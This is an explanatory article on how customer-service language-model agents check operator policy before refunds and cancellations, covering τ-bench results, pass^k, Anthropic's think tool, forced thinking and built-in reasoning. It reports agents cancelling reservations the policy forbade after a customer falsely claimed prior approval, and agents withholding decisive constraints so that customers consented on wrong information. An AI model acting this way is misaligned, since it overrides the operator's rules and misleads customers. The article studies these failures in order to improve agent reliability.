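# How customer-service agents reason over written policy before they act

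## Service agents, written rules and actions that are hard to undo

A service agent is a customer-service program built on a language model. It talks with customers in ordinary language and can call tools that act on the records of its operator, such as an airline, a shop or a phone company. It can look up, refund, cancel or rebook an order with no employee in between. Companies already run such agents. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes them as production software that handles customer service and adjudicates disputes.

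Operators give customer-service agents a written policy to keep them from granting every customer request. The policy usually goes in the system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before the conversation begins. The agent may still break the policy, because the customer's latest message also influences what the model produces next. Developers therefore add policy checks, which compare a planned action with the applicable rules before the action runs. Some checks only give the model a tool for writing down its thoughts, while stricter ones require it to complete a checklist before it can issue a refund.

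### The agent loop

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) print the full system prompt of their test agent in *τ²-Bench*. The short prompt describes the model as a customer service agent, allows it either to send a message or to make a tool call in each turn, and instructs it to "try to be helpful and always follow the policy", followed by the policy itself. In most conversations the agent can do both, but helpfulness and the policy conflict when a customer wants something the rules forbid.

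After each customer message, the model either replies in text or makes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as a reservation number. The surrounding software runs the tool call, appends the result to the conversation and runs the model again on everything so far. This repeats until the model replies to the customer. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) write a single turn as a chain that starts with the customer's message, continues with one or more tool calls and their database results, and ends with the reply, with the model deciding how many calls to make.

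A read call only looks up information, while a write call, such as a refund, cancellation or booking, changes records. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) cautiously counts a call as a write call if it may change data or if its tool is not declared read-only.

The basic loop does not mark when the model moves from reading data to changing it. After the model receives the reservation record, its next output can be a question, a refusal or the cancellation itself.

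Before the write call, an agent that has misread a rule, or told the customer something false about it, can still correct the mistake in its next message. After the call, the money is on its way and the booking is gone. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) uses a prompt that labels write actions irreversible and is meant to make the model reconsider just before taking one. The prompt also covers writes that the policy allows but that block something the customer still needs, such as a flight change on a reservation the agent has just cancelled. Agents can also get the amount wrong. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list cases in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct sum.

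The booking software in the τ²-bench airline does not block cancellations that the policy forbids. The policy explicitly warns that the cancellation tool does not check the cancellation rules, and it includes a similar warning for flight changes, so the agent has to check the rules itself. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) calls this an enforcement gap. The policy also requires the agent to list the details and obtain an explicit yes from the customer before it updates the booking database. This protects customers from changes they did not want, but it does not prevent changes that they want and the policy forbids.

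### The passenger who may not cancel

Take a passenger with an economy ticket who asks to cancel because of a change of plans. Under the τ²-bench airline policy the agent must first obtain the passenger's user ID, the reservation number and the reason. If the passenger has already flown any part of the trip, the agent has to transfer the case to a human. Otherwise it may cancel if at least one of these conditions holds:

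- the passenger booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline has cancelled the flight;
- the cabin is business;
- the passenger has travel insurance, and the insurance covers the reason.

The rule permits cancellation if any one of the four conditions is true, so a refusal is correct only if all four are false. An agent that stops reading after the 24-hour rule may refuse a business passenger who was entitled to cancel.

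In the example, all four conditions are false. The passenger booked days ago, the flight is going ahead, the cabin is economy and the reservation has no insurance. The passenger insists otherwise, and adds that an earlier representative approved the cancellation.

Almost all the facts that decide the case are in the reservation record or the policy text, neither of which the passenger can edit. The record gives the booking time, cabin and insurance status, and the policy gives the current date and time, so the agent can check the 24-hour condition by subtraction. Only the reason comes from the passenger, and it makes no difference without insurance. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes test customers who challenge this rule by relabelling an accidental booking as a change of plan or by repeatedly asking for an exception, but neither tactic makes any of the four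 conditions true.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent still failing on a nearly identical case. A customer whose plans had changed wanted to cancel an uninsured economy reservation made more than 24 hours earlier, and cited an earlier representative's approval. The agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model with its reasoning mode switched off, treated the booking as still inside the 24-hour window. The customer agreed to the cancellation, believing a full refund was available, and the agent cancelled the reservation, although the policy forbade this even with the customer's consent. When a separate program checked each write call, the agent explained that the ticket did not qualify, left the reservation alone and passed the request to a human.

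### How τ-bench and τ²-bench test this

Much of the evidence on policy checks comes from one family of tests. Sierra, a company that builds and deploys service agents, launched the first, τ-bench, in June 2024 with a retail and an airline domain. In 2025, Barres and colleagues released τ²-bench, which revised both domains and added a telecom domain. The third and current version is Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*.

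Each domain has a database, a set of tools, a policy and a list of tasks. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. One retail script, for instance, has the customer ask to drop an air purifier from an order, then ask to cancel the whole order, and then back out if the refund cannot go to a gift card. The sizes in τ²-bench are modest:

| Domain | Agent's database | Agent's tools | Tasks |
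|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 7 write, 6 read | 115 |
| Airline | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations | 6 write, 6 read | 50 |
| Telecom | 5 plans, 9 lines, 4 customers | 6 write, 7 read | 114 |

A program scores retail and airline tasks by comparing the final database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. For some tasks, it also searches the agent's messages for information the customer needed. An agent that refuses the passenger after checking all four conditions therefore gets the same score as one that refuses on a hunch.

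In telecom, the customer also has tools, 15 that read the state of a simulated phone and 15 that change it. The agent may have to talk the customer through switching off airplane mode or reseating a SIM card, and the task counts as solved if, for example, the phone ends up with service. This was hard for the models of early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 74 percent of retail tasks and 56 percent of airline tasks, but 34 percent of telecom tasks.

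For policy checks, the important distinction is between refusal tasks and action tasks, and it applies across the domains. In a refusal task, such as the passenger's request, the policy forbids what the customer asks, so the agent should not make the write. In an action task, the agent should complete the required steps and then make a permitted write. To cancel a shop order, for example, it has to identify the customer, check that the order is still pending, get an acceptable reason and get the customer's confirmation. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, argue that requests that conflict with the policy are better at separating good tests from weak ones, because nearly every task touches most of the rules in some way but few tasks challenge a particular rule.

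An agent can pass refusal tasks by doing nothing, though. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returned immediately without taking any action passed 38 percent of the original airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. A check that makes an agent reluctant to act can raise its score on refusal tasks while making it fail tasks that require action, so the two kinds of task need separate scores.

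### Counting consistency: pass^k

An operator whose agent refuses the passenger three times out of four still cancels every fourth ticket it should have left alone. An average success rate hides this, and τ-bench introduced a stricter measure for it. Pass^k is the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If a task has had n runs and c of them succeeded, the estimate for that task is

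pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes.

If the agent handles the passenger correctly in three of four runs, pass^1 = 3/4 = 0.75, the ordinary success rate. For k = 2, three of the six possible pairs of runs contain no failure, so pass^2 = 3/6 = 0.5. For k = 4, the only possible group includes the failed run, so pass^4 = 0.

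GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, solved about 61 percent of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task on all eight attempts, was around 25 percent. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran the later GPT-5 four times on every task. Its success rate fell from 60 percent on a single attempt to 44 percent on all four in airline, and from 79 to 58 percent in retail. If every airline task had the same 60 percent chance of success, GPT-5 would have passed all four attempts only about 13 percent of the time (0.60 to the fourth power). Since it did so 44 percent of the time, it must have been passing some tasks nearly every time and failing others nearly every time. A good share of its errors were therefore repeated on the same tasks, which gives a policy check consistent errors to correct.

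### What happened when the policy went missing

τ-bench (2024) tested how much the policy text contributes by deleting it from the prompt and running GPT-4o again. The success rate fell from 61.2 to 56.8 percent in the retail domain and from 33.2 to 10.8 percent in the airline domain.

The most likely explanation is that a model can infer a shop's rules from general knowledge. Customers can usually change an order that has not shipped, and they can return goods only after they arrive. Airline rules are more arbitrary. An agent could not infer that this airline lets basic economy passengers change cabins but not flights, or that it gives silver members in economy two free bags.

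The tools may also account for part of the gap. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, counted 32 policy-level checks in the retail tools of τ²-bench and 18 in the airline tools. A retail order also changes status after a write, and the software then rejects further changes, whereas an airline reservation keeps its status and can be changed again. If the 2024 tools worked in much the same way, a retail agent without a policy would have received error messages in places where the airline agent's calls went through. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, and Cao gives the same caution about comparing only two domains.

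A policy check can help only where common sense does not already give the answer and the software does not already enforce it. The passenger's cancellation meets both conditions, because an agent would naturally help a customer out of an unwanted booking and the tool would allow it.

On the airline tasks, GPT-4o with the full policy scored 33.2 percent, below the 38 percent scored by an agent that does nothing. Without the policy it scored 10.8 percent, which suggests that a helpful model often changes airline records improperly when it hasn't been given the rules. On the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes, an active agent can hardly fail except by changing records it should have left alone. Even if all of GPT-4o's successes were on those tasks, it failed at least 27 of the 38 percentage points, so it must have made an improper change in about seven in ten attempts at them. This is a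 rough lower bound, and it ignores runs that ended in a technical failure.

The τ-bench developers also sorted 36 failed GPT-4o runs by cause. About a quarter, some nine runs, were wrong decisions under the rules. Most of the rest came from trouble in reasoning over the database and from requests with several parts, of which the agent finished only some. Even a flawless reading of the policy would have left most of these failures in place, unless the check also covered the facts and amounts that went into the call. (The developers tried a function for writing down thoughts that year too, a forerunner of the think tool.)

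These 2024 results no longer measure what current models can do. *XYEval* (2026) reports τ²-bench scores of 90.0 percent in airline and 89.5 percent in retail for OpenAI's GPT 5.5, and 86.0 and 88.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The tests have also changed, which makes scores from different years harder to compare. By Cao's count, τ³-bench changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks.

A gap between the airline and retail domains remains, however. When *XYEval* added misleading suggestions to the tasks, GPT 5.5's score fell from 90.0 to 52.0 percent in airline but only from 89.5 to 78.1 percent in retail. Claude Opus 4.8's scores fell less, by 22 points in airline and about 10 in retail. Airline agents can face the same kind of misleading suggestion when a passenger claims that somebody has already approved a cancellation.

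## The think tool

When a passenger claims that somebody has already approved the cancellation, the agent must decide both what to reply and whether to make the write call. In the basic loop, the model's next output is already either the reply or the call. The think tool, which only records the text the model writes into it, lets the model write before choosing its reply or action.

### The definition and a single call

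Developers define the think tool in the same format as a tool that looks up a reservation. Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025), a post on the company's engineering blog, prints a definition that comes from τ-bench. It has three parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | `think` |
| Description | Tells the model that it can use the tool to think, that a call brings no new information and leaves the database unchanged, and that the tool suits complex reasoning or keeping something in memory |
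| Input | One required text field, `thought` |

Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, a blog note on Anthropic's post, explains that this tool, unlike most, does not run a program. It is a no-op, an instruction that has no effect, and the software only needs to return something so that the loop can continue. *ThinkTool (Think)* reproduces the code of a think tool in a coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude. The code returns the fixed sentence "Your thought has been logged." and marks the tool as read-only, so the agent needs no permission to use it.

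For the passenger with the economy ticket, a call runs like this:

1. The model makes a read call for the reservation, and the software appends the record to the conversation.
2. The model calls `think` and writes its reasoning into the `thought` field.
3. The software returns the acknowledgement and changes nothing in the airline's records.
4. The software runs the model again on the whole conversation, which now includes the thought, and the model replies to the passenger or makes another call.

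A good thought at the second step might read:

```
Request: cancel the reservation. Reason given: change of plans.
Flown segments: none, so no transfer to a human on that ground.
The policy allows cancellation if ANY of these holds:
- Booked in the last 24 hours? Booked 10 May 11:20, now 15 May 15:00. No.
- Airline cancelled the flight? Status: on schedule. No.
- Business cabin? The record shows economy. No.
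- Insurance that covers the reason? The record shows no insurance. No.
Approval by an earlier representative: not one of the conditions.
Decision: do not cancel.
Tell the passenger that the policy rules out a cancellation, and why.
```

The thought lists all four conditions with a value from the record next to each, so a reader would be able to see a mistake such as a wrong subtraction of dates. A language model produces its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. A refusal is therefore more likely after four answers of "No" and a decision than right after the passenger's insistence.

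The tool does not enforce any of this. The model could write the thought above and call the cancellation tool in its next step, and the software would carry out the call. The definition also doesn't require the thought to be useful. The text field would accept "The passenger wants to cancel, so I will confirm the details and then process the cancellation," which only restates the plan.

### The first trial and Anthropic's test

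The τ-bench developers gave their tool-calling agents a think function in 2024 and saw no gain. A plausible reason is that models at the time had little training in reasoning through a tool call. The function remained an optional part of the benchmark's code, and *ThinkTool (Think)* shows that the coding agent's developers credited τ-bench as their inspiration.

Anthropic returned to it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its main model of early 2025. The scores it reported at the model's release already depended on something similar. According to Data Phoenix's *Anthropic raises the stakes in the generative AI race*, the model scored 81.2 percent in retail and 58.4 percent in airline with access to a "planning" tool that encouraged it to write down its thoughts. The post of 20 March 2025 compared this kind of setup with others. In the airline domain Anthropic ran four configurations: the plain agent;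 the agent with extended thinking, Claude's built-in reasoning before a response; the agent with the think tool; and the agent with the think tool and what Anthropic called an optimized prompt. The pass^k scores were:

| Airline | k=1 | k=2 | k=3 | k=4 | k=5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think tool and prompt | 0.584 | 0.444 | 0.384 | 0.356 | 0.340 |
| Think tool | 0.404 | 0.254 | 0.186 | 0.140 | 0.100 |
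| Extended thinking | 0.412 | 0.290 | 0.232 | 0.192 | 0.160 |
| Plain agent | 0.332 | 0.206 | 0.148 | 0.116 | 0.100 |

The retail test had no arm with a special prompt:

| Retail | k=1 | k=2 | k=3 | k=4 | k=5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think tool | 0.812 | 0.735 | 0.685 | 0.650 | 0.626 |
| Extended thinking | 0.770 | 0.681 | 0.623 | 0.581 | 0.548 |
| Plain agent | 0.783 | 0.695 | 0.643 | 0.607 | 0.583 |

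The post's text and table give different airline figures. According to the text, the tool with the prompt raised pass^1 from 0.370 to 0.570, a relative gain of 54 percent, while the table's values imply 76 percent. Anthropic does not explain the difference. The gain is large either way, with about ten to thirteen more of the 50 airline tasks completed.

The think tool on its own did much less. It raised airline pass^1 by 0.072, or between three and four tasks, but the advantage was gone by k = 5, where the agent's chance of getting a task right five times in a row was 0.100 with or without the tool. Anthropic's statement that the improvements held up to k = 5 is true for retail, where the gap grew from 0.029 to 0.043, and for the airline agent with the prompt, but not for the airline agent with only the tool. An operator who wants the agent to refuse the passenger every time, not just more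 often, would have gained little from the tool alone.

Extended thinking matched the unprompted tool in airline on a single attempt and did a little better over five, but in retail it scored slightly below the plain agent at every k.

Anthropic also tested an adapted think tool on SWE-bench, where a model fixes bugs in real software. The tool improved performance by 1.6 percent on average, based on 30 runs with it and 144 without. The effect is small but statistically significant, and this comparison isolates the tool better than the best airline result does. However, SWE-bench tests coding, where the agent has no customer to answer and no operator policy limiting what it may change.

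### What was in the prompt

The optimized prompt included instructions for the model to use the think tool as a scratchpad before any action, and before any reply that follows a tool result. In the scratchpad, the model was supposed to list the rules that apply to the request, check that it had all the required information, verify that the planned action complied with the policy, and check the tool results for errors. Two worked examples followed the instructions.

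The first example, like the running case, concerns a customer who wants to cancel a flight. The model should collect the user ID, the reservation ID and the reason, and ask whether the booking is less than 24 hours old. If it is older, the model should check the ticket class and the insurance. It should also verify that the customer has not flown any segment, and get confirmation before acting. The example omits one of the four conditions in the τ²-bench policy, which covers flights cancelled by the airline. An agent that copied the example would reach the right answer for the passenger with the economy ticket but could wrongly refuse a passenger whose flight the airline had cancelled.

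The second example calculates the baggage fees on a booking for three economy passengers with two checked bags each. A regular member gets one free bag per passenger, so the three extra bags cost $150. Silver and gold members pay nothing because their allowances cover both bags. The example then repeats the payment limits (one travel certificate, one credit card, three gift cards) and ends with a five-step plan.

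Besides an instruction to think, the prompt contained at least three things that might have helped even without a think tool: guidance on when to think, an example of how to check the rules, and worked versions of some of the airline's more arbitrary rules. A model can list the applicable rules in ordinary text before it acts, or in its extended thinking. Anthropic gave the optimized prompt to neither the plain agent nor the agent with extended thinking, so its test can't separate the prompt's effect from the tool's. In the table, adding the prompt to the agent that already had the tool raised pass^1 from 0.404 to 0.584, two and a half times the gain from adding the tool to the plain agent. At k = 5, all of the improvement over the plain agent came with the prompt.

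Anthropic's explanation is that examples of how to think helped most in the airline domain because its policy is complex, while a space to think was enough in the easier retail domain. This fits the results, but it remains a guess because the retail agent never received a prompt of its own. Anthropic also does not say which tasks it used to optimize the prompt. If it tuned the examples on the same 50 tasks it then scored, the result would overstate the method's benefit. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of a public leaderboard for agents, reports known faults in grading or specification, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 tasks. All four configurations were tested on the same tasks, so the comparison between them is somewhat protected, but the faults make the absolute scores hard to interpret.

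Based on these results, Anthropic's post recommended the tool for three kinds of work: analysing tool results before acting, following detailed policies, and making a series of decisions in which mistakes have serious consequences. It found no improvement where a single tool call, or several independent calls at once, would finish the job, or where the agent had few constraints. Long instructions on how to think worked better in the system prompt than in the tool's description. Anthropic noted that the tool adds text for the model to read and write, but otherwise saw little downside, since the tool changes nothing unless the model uses it.

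On 15 December 2025, Anthropic added a note at the top of the post recommending extended thinking over a dedicated think tool in most cases. It said that extended thinking had improved since its release and offered similar benefits with better integration and performance. The note includes no new τ-bench scores, so it reflects a judgement about later models and does not overturn the 2025 measurements. The extended thinking setting has since changed too. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards no longer accept a manually set thinking budget and instead use a mode called adaptive thinking.

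The think tool may still help when an operator runs a model without built-in reasoning, as in the DeepSeek case described earlier, but the results for Claude do not show whether such a model would benefit.

### Forced thinking in other models

Willison expected the trick to work for models from other companies too. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this so far in *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*. They gave agents a think tool and required them to use it, a setup called forced thinking. In an important difference from Anthropic's setup, the instruction told the agent to call `think` about its next step before every reply and every other tool call, and gave this order the highest priority. It contained no worked examples and did not ask the agent to list the rules.

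The February 2026 version of the study covers seven models, none of them a Claude model, and three scenarios. Two are the retail and airline domains of τ-bench. The third is a phone assistant from a benchmark called ToolSandbox, with 224 tasks, such as setting reminders. The phone score measures how closely the agent's actions match a reference sequence of milestones, so it is not a success rate. For four of the models, the scores in percent without and with forced thinking were:

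| Model | Retail | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 → 73.2 | 50.0 → 42.0 | 67.3 → 61.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.0 → 68.1 | 58.0 → 52.0 | 69.2 → 68.9 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 → 57.9 | 44.0 → 42.0 | 66.5 → 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.0 → 66.4 | 54.2 → 58.0 | 69.4 → 69.2 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did far worse than any of these, falling from 58 to 20 percent in airline and losing at least 30 points in retail. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b lost about six points in retail and at least 14 in airline. DeepSeek's gain in airline is the only improvement by any of these six models in any scenario, though several of the losses, especially on the phone tasks, are too small to be meaningful.

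A revised version, retitled *Thinking Is Not Telling*, keeps three scenarios and reports on five models. Its results are more mixed. GPT-4.1's score rose from 44.0 to 52.0 percent in airline but fell from 73.3 to 65.5 percent in retail, and GPT-5's airline score fell from 50.7 to 42.0 percent.

The two versions show that a single airline score is weak evidence. With forced thinking, GPT-4.1 scored 52.0 percent in both. Without it, the model scored 58.0 percent in the first version and 44.0 percent in the second, a difference of seven tasks out of 50, which turned a six-point loss into an eight-point gain. The losses that appear in both versions are more reliable. GPT-5 lost eight or nine points in airline, and GPT-4.1 lost points in retail, although the size of its retail loss went from about one point to nearly eight.

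The first version also tested a second way of making models think, called ReAct, in which the agent works in plain text and writes a thought before each action. If thinking itself caused the losses, they should have appeared here too. In retail, four of the seven models scored lower, including the small Qwen3-30B, which fell from 54 to 23 percent. But in airline, five of the seven improved, Gemini stayed the same, and only GPT-4o got worse. Li and colleagues describe the trend as similar across both formats, which is hard to reconcile with the airline scores.

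Gemini lost 38 points on the airline tasks when it had to use a tool call to think, and none when it thought in text. The drop seems more likely to come from difficulty with the required call, perhaps in keeping to the format at every step, than from the content of its thoughts.

### What the customer never hears

Li and colleagues offer another explanation for the losses, which is that an agent that has to think before each step puts more of its effort into text the customer can't read and tells the customer less. In these tests, only the agent can see the policy and the database, so the customer learns about them only from the agent. The customer then agrees to something that the missing information would have ruled out.

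The clearest case is a retail customer who wants to return several items and also cancel a garden hose from a new order. The customer's script says to leave the order as it is if the hose can't be cancelled alone. The shop can only cancel whole orders. Without forced thinking, the agent mentioned this when it asked for confirmation, and the customer dropped the cancellation. With forced thinking, the agent wrote a thought about confirming the details, the refund method and the reason for cancelling, and then asked the customer to confirm cancelling the hose. The customer confirmed, and the task failed.

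An airline case went wrong in the same way. A customer with a one-stop outbound flight wanted a nonstop one and had forgotten that the return flight was already nonstop. The agent with forced thinking found nonstop flights in both directions and listed four for the return, without mentioning that the customer was already booked on one of them. The customer picked a different one, which led to a needless change. The agent without forced thinking first read out the existing booking and said the return flight would stay as it was.

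Both agents asked the customer for a choice or a confirmation before acting, as a policy of explicit consent requires, but they left out the fact that mattered, so the consent gave no protection. The same problem occurred in the earlier DeepSeek case, where the customer agreed to cancel an economy ticket believing that a full refund was available.

The printed thoughts do not suggest that these agents worked out the constraint and withheld it. In the hose case, the thought omits the rule that the shop cancels only whole orders, and Li and colleagues write that it overlooks the constraint. In the airline case, the thought includes nonstop flights for both directions but not the fact that the customer already holds one. The agents had the necessary facts in their context, in the policy or in a tool result, but did not mention them in their thoughts or messages.

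Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split the thoughts from a fifth of the recorded conversations into single statements and sort them. Each statement either planned an action (a tool call or a message to the customer) or described the situation (what the customer wants or what the database contains). More than half of the GPT models' statements were plans. No category covered comparing a plan with a rule, so the analysis cannot show how often the agents used their thoughts to check policy. Still, an agent that mostly writes down what it will do next is using the tool in the way that helps least in the passenger's case.

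### Measuring disclosure

To test the explanation beyond single cases, Li and colleagues first counted messages of at least 150 tokens (words or parts of words). With forced thinking, the number of these long messages per conversation fell from 1.24 to 0.40 for DeepSeek-V3.1, from 0.64 to 0.12 for GPT-4o, and from 1.42 to 0.16 for Qwen3-30B. It did not change significantly for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. These two models had some of the worst losses in the study, so shorter messages can't explain those losses.

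Because length is only a rough measure of content, the study also split the agents' messages into single statements. It classified each statement as either information disclosure (reporting what the agent has found or listing options) or a request for the customer to answer or do something. Disclosure fell for nearly all models.

GPT-4.1 did this sorting too, and the researchers checked it against a human expert on 20 DeepSeek conversations, half of them with forced thinking. GPT-4.1 counted 47.8 disclosures per conversation without forced thinking and 32.5 with it. The human counted 47.1 and 37.8. Both found a drop, but the human's was 20 percent and the model's 32, so the automatic counts may overstate the effect. (The sample is small, and the conversations with and without forced thinking need not have been equally long.)

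The revised version sorts disclosures into five finer categories. One of these, constraints, covers telling the customer what the rules or the system do not allow, which is the kind of disclosure at issue in the hose case. Constraints were hard to label consistently. When the model labelled the same messages twice, its two sets of labels for constraints had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Requiring the model to cite evidence for each label raised kappa to 0.87.

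### Rewriting the decisive message

Disclosure and success may drop together without one causing the other. An intervention experiment in the revised version tests this by changing what the agent told the customer. The researchers paired a failed conversation with a successful one on the same task and rewrote a message that the failing agent had sent before its first write call in one of three ways. They added the information that the successful agent had disclosed, added the content of the failing agent's own thought, or made the message longer without adding information. The last two are controls. If any extra text helped, the longer message should do as well as the informative one, and if the agent had known the answer all along, showing the customer its thought should be enough.

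In one retail task, the customer wanted to return a hose and a backpack and exchange a pair of boots, all from the same order. The shop allows either a return or an exchange on an order, but not both. The agent's original message listed both requests, quoted the $23.99 refund on the boots and asked for confirmation.

The first rewrite added two sentences explaining that the agent could handle only one kind of request for this order and asking the customer to choose. The second added the agent's thought that all the items belonged to one order and that the new boots were in stock. The third thanked the customer at length and repeated every detail in fuller sentences. Only the first gives the customer a reason to change the request. In its thought, the agent noted the fact that should have led it to the rule, that everything was in one order, but it then prepared the confirmation without stating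 the rule.

This distinction is useful to operators because showing customers an agent's thoughts would solve the problem only if the agent had reached the right conclusion and withheld it. It would not have helped in this case, because the agent still needed to consider which rules apply to a return and an exchange on the same order. Anthropic's optimized prompt included this step, unlike the bare instruction to think.

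### A prompt for telling customers more

The remedy in the February version is a short addition to the end of the policy. It tells the agent to interact actively with the customer and to disclose as much as possible about the current state of the database and any changes that might follow. It includes no examples from the tasks. Li and colleagues tested it on three models, and the success rates in percent without and with the addition were:

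| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0 → 67.0 | 44.0 → 46.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8 → 70.4 | 58.0 → 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.0 → 74.8 | 52.0 → 56.0 |

No score fell, and the addition adds almost no overhead. The gains are small, at two or three tasks in retail and at most two in airline. DeepSeek's airline score without forced thinking is 52.0 percent here but 54.2 percent in the study's main comparison, so variation in the baseline could account for about half of its four-point gain.

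These agents were also working without forced thinking. They did slightly better when they told customers more, which supports the idea that disclosure matters, but the test does not show that the prompt repairs the damage from forced thinking. For GPT-4o in retail, forced thinking lowered the score by about six points, while the prompt raised the score of an agent working without forced thinking by about three.

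More disclosure should help most in action tasks, where the customer has to choose among permitted options and can choose badly. The passenger with the economy ticket has no such choice. Hearing all four conditions would make the refusal easier to understand, but the passenger would still meet none of them. A passenger who has insurance is a harder case, because the outcome depends on the reason for cancelling, which only the passenger can supply. If the agent explains which reasons the insurance covers before asking for the passenger's own, the passenger can easily claim a covered reason.

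## Built-in reasoning and how models are trained to consult rules

A think tool gives a model a place to write out its reasoning, but the operator's prompt has to teach it what to write there. With built-in reasoning, the developer has already trained the model to reason in writing, unprompted, before it answers or calls a tool. Operators increasingly get this whether or not they ask for it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, both reject requests to run without it. For the passenger with the economy ticket, it matters whether the model reasons at the right moment and whether training has taught it to reason about the cancellation rules.

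### How it differs from a think tool

Built-in reasoning involves no tool call. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of the company's developer documentation, describes separate "thinking" blocks that arrive ahead of the reply or the tool call. The practical differences are these:

| | Think tool | Built-in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the habit | Mostly the operator's prompt | The developer's training |
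| When it happens | When the model calls the tool, or before every step under forced thinking | When the model judges that a request needs it |
| What the operator can read | The full text | A summary at most |
| What stays in the conversation | The full text, like any other tool call | Depends on the model |

Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning. A different model summarizes it, and most current Claude models omit the summary unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and offers summaries. An operator who wants to know why an agent cancelled the passenger's ticket can therefore read a think-tool note word for word, but can read only a summary of built-in reasoning.

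### Reasoning after a tool result

The reservation record contains the facts that decide the passenger's case, so a model that reasons only before looking up the record can plan to check the four conditions but can't actually check them.

Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives an example of reasoning between tool calls, which Anthropic calls interleaved thinking. A user asks what 150 units at $50 each would bring in, and how that compares with average monthly revenue. Without interleaved thinking, the model reasons only once, before calling a calculator, querying a database and answering. With it, the model also reasons about the calculator's result of $7,500 before querying the database, and about the average before answering.

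According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not support interleaved thinking, while the Claude 4 models did. So in Anthropic's 2025 test of the think tool, the agent with the tool could write a thought after the reservation record came back, whereas the agent with extended thinking could reason only at the start of its turn. Some of the tool's lead in retail may be due to this difference in timing. By the time Anthropic recommended extended thinking over the tool in most cases, its newer models no longer had this limitation.

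Interleaving is now automatic on Claude models that use adaptive thinking, but it isn't guaranteed at every step. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the model usually does most of its reasoning in the first request after a new user message. It can skip reasoning in requests that only process tool results, even at the two highest effort settings, and it tends to reason less per request as a conversation grows. This is awkward for policy checks because the reservation record is a tool result and a passenger who keeps insisting makes the conversation longer.

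The airline's confirmation rule helps somewhat. The agent needs an explicit yes before it cancels, so the write call should follow a new message from the passenger, which is where the model is most likely to reason. But if the model skipped the check earlier, it has already asked the passenger to confirm a cancellation that the policy forbids.

An operator can also accidentally switch reasoning off by forcing a model to call a tool, for instance to make it fill in a structured form. Claude models that accept forced calls make the call without reasoning first. Several of the newest Claude models reject forced calls.

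Progress updates, which some recent Claude models write between tool calls, are easy to confuse with policy checks. They are short notes for the person watching the agent about what it has just found and what it will do next. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that removes the reasoning at the start of a turn and keeps these updates. "Found the reservation, now cancelling it" would be a good progress update, even though it doesn't address whether the policy allows the cancellation.

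### What the model keeps from earlier turns

Suppose the agent checks all four conditions and refuses, and the passenger then brings up the earlier representative's approval. Depending on the model, the agent may or may not still have its earlier reasoning at that point.

Within a single turn, developers have to send Claude's reasoning back with each tool result so that the model can continue from it. Opus models from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and Sonnet models from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onwards keep all reasoning from earlier turns by default. Older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to Claude Haiku 4.5, lose it when the customer sends another message. OpenAI made the same change with GPT-5.6, which by default receives the available reasoning from earlier turns. Earlier OpenAI models receive only the current turn's reasoning.

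An agent that has lost its earlier reasoning still has the policy, the reservation record and its own refusal in its context. It can repeat the check, but it can no longer see the four "No" answers that led to the refusal. Those answers would still be in its context if it had recorded them in a think-tool note.

It is hard to tell how much keeping earlier reasoning matters for refusals. Anthropic states that keeping it does not hurt performance, which is a weaker claim than saying it helps. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the Chinese developer MiniMax attributed failures of its M2 model to applications that dropped the reasoning from earlier rounds. It blamed OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions format, which cannot send that reasoning back. The quoted passage gives no measurements. But the mistake is easy to make and could also occur in a benchmark run, in which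 case a score "with reasoning" would come from an agent without access to its earlier reasoning.

Changing the prompt during a conversation has a similar effect. On recent Claude models, editing the system prompt invalidates the reasoning blocks that follow the change, and the request can fail. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI removes reasoning that follows an edited part of the history, but appending new material is safe. An operator who wants to add the cancellation rules only when a customer asks to cancel should therefore append them rather than edit the original prompt.

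### Effort settings

On current models, developers choose an effort level instead of a thinking budget. Anthropic offers up to five levels, from low to max, and OpenAI up to seven, starting from none, though a given model may not support them all. Within a level, both companies' models reason less about requests that look simple, as the passenger's does.

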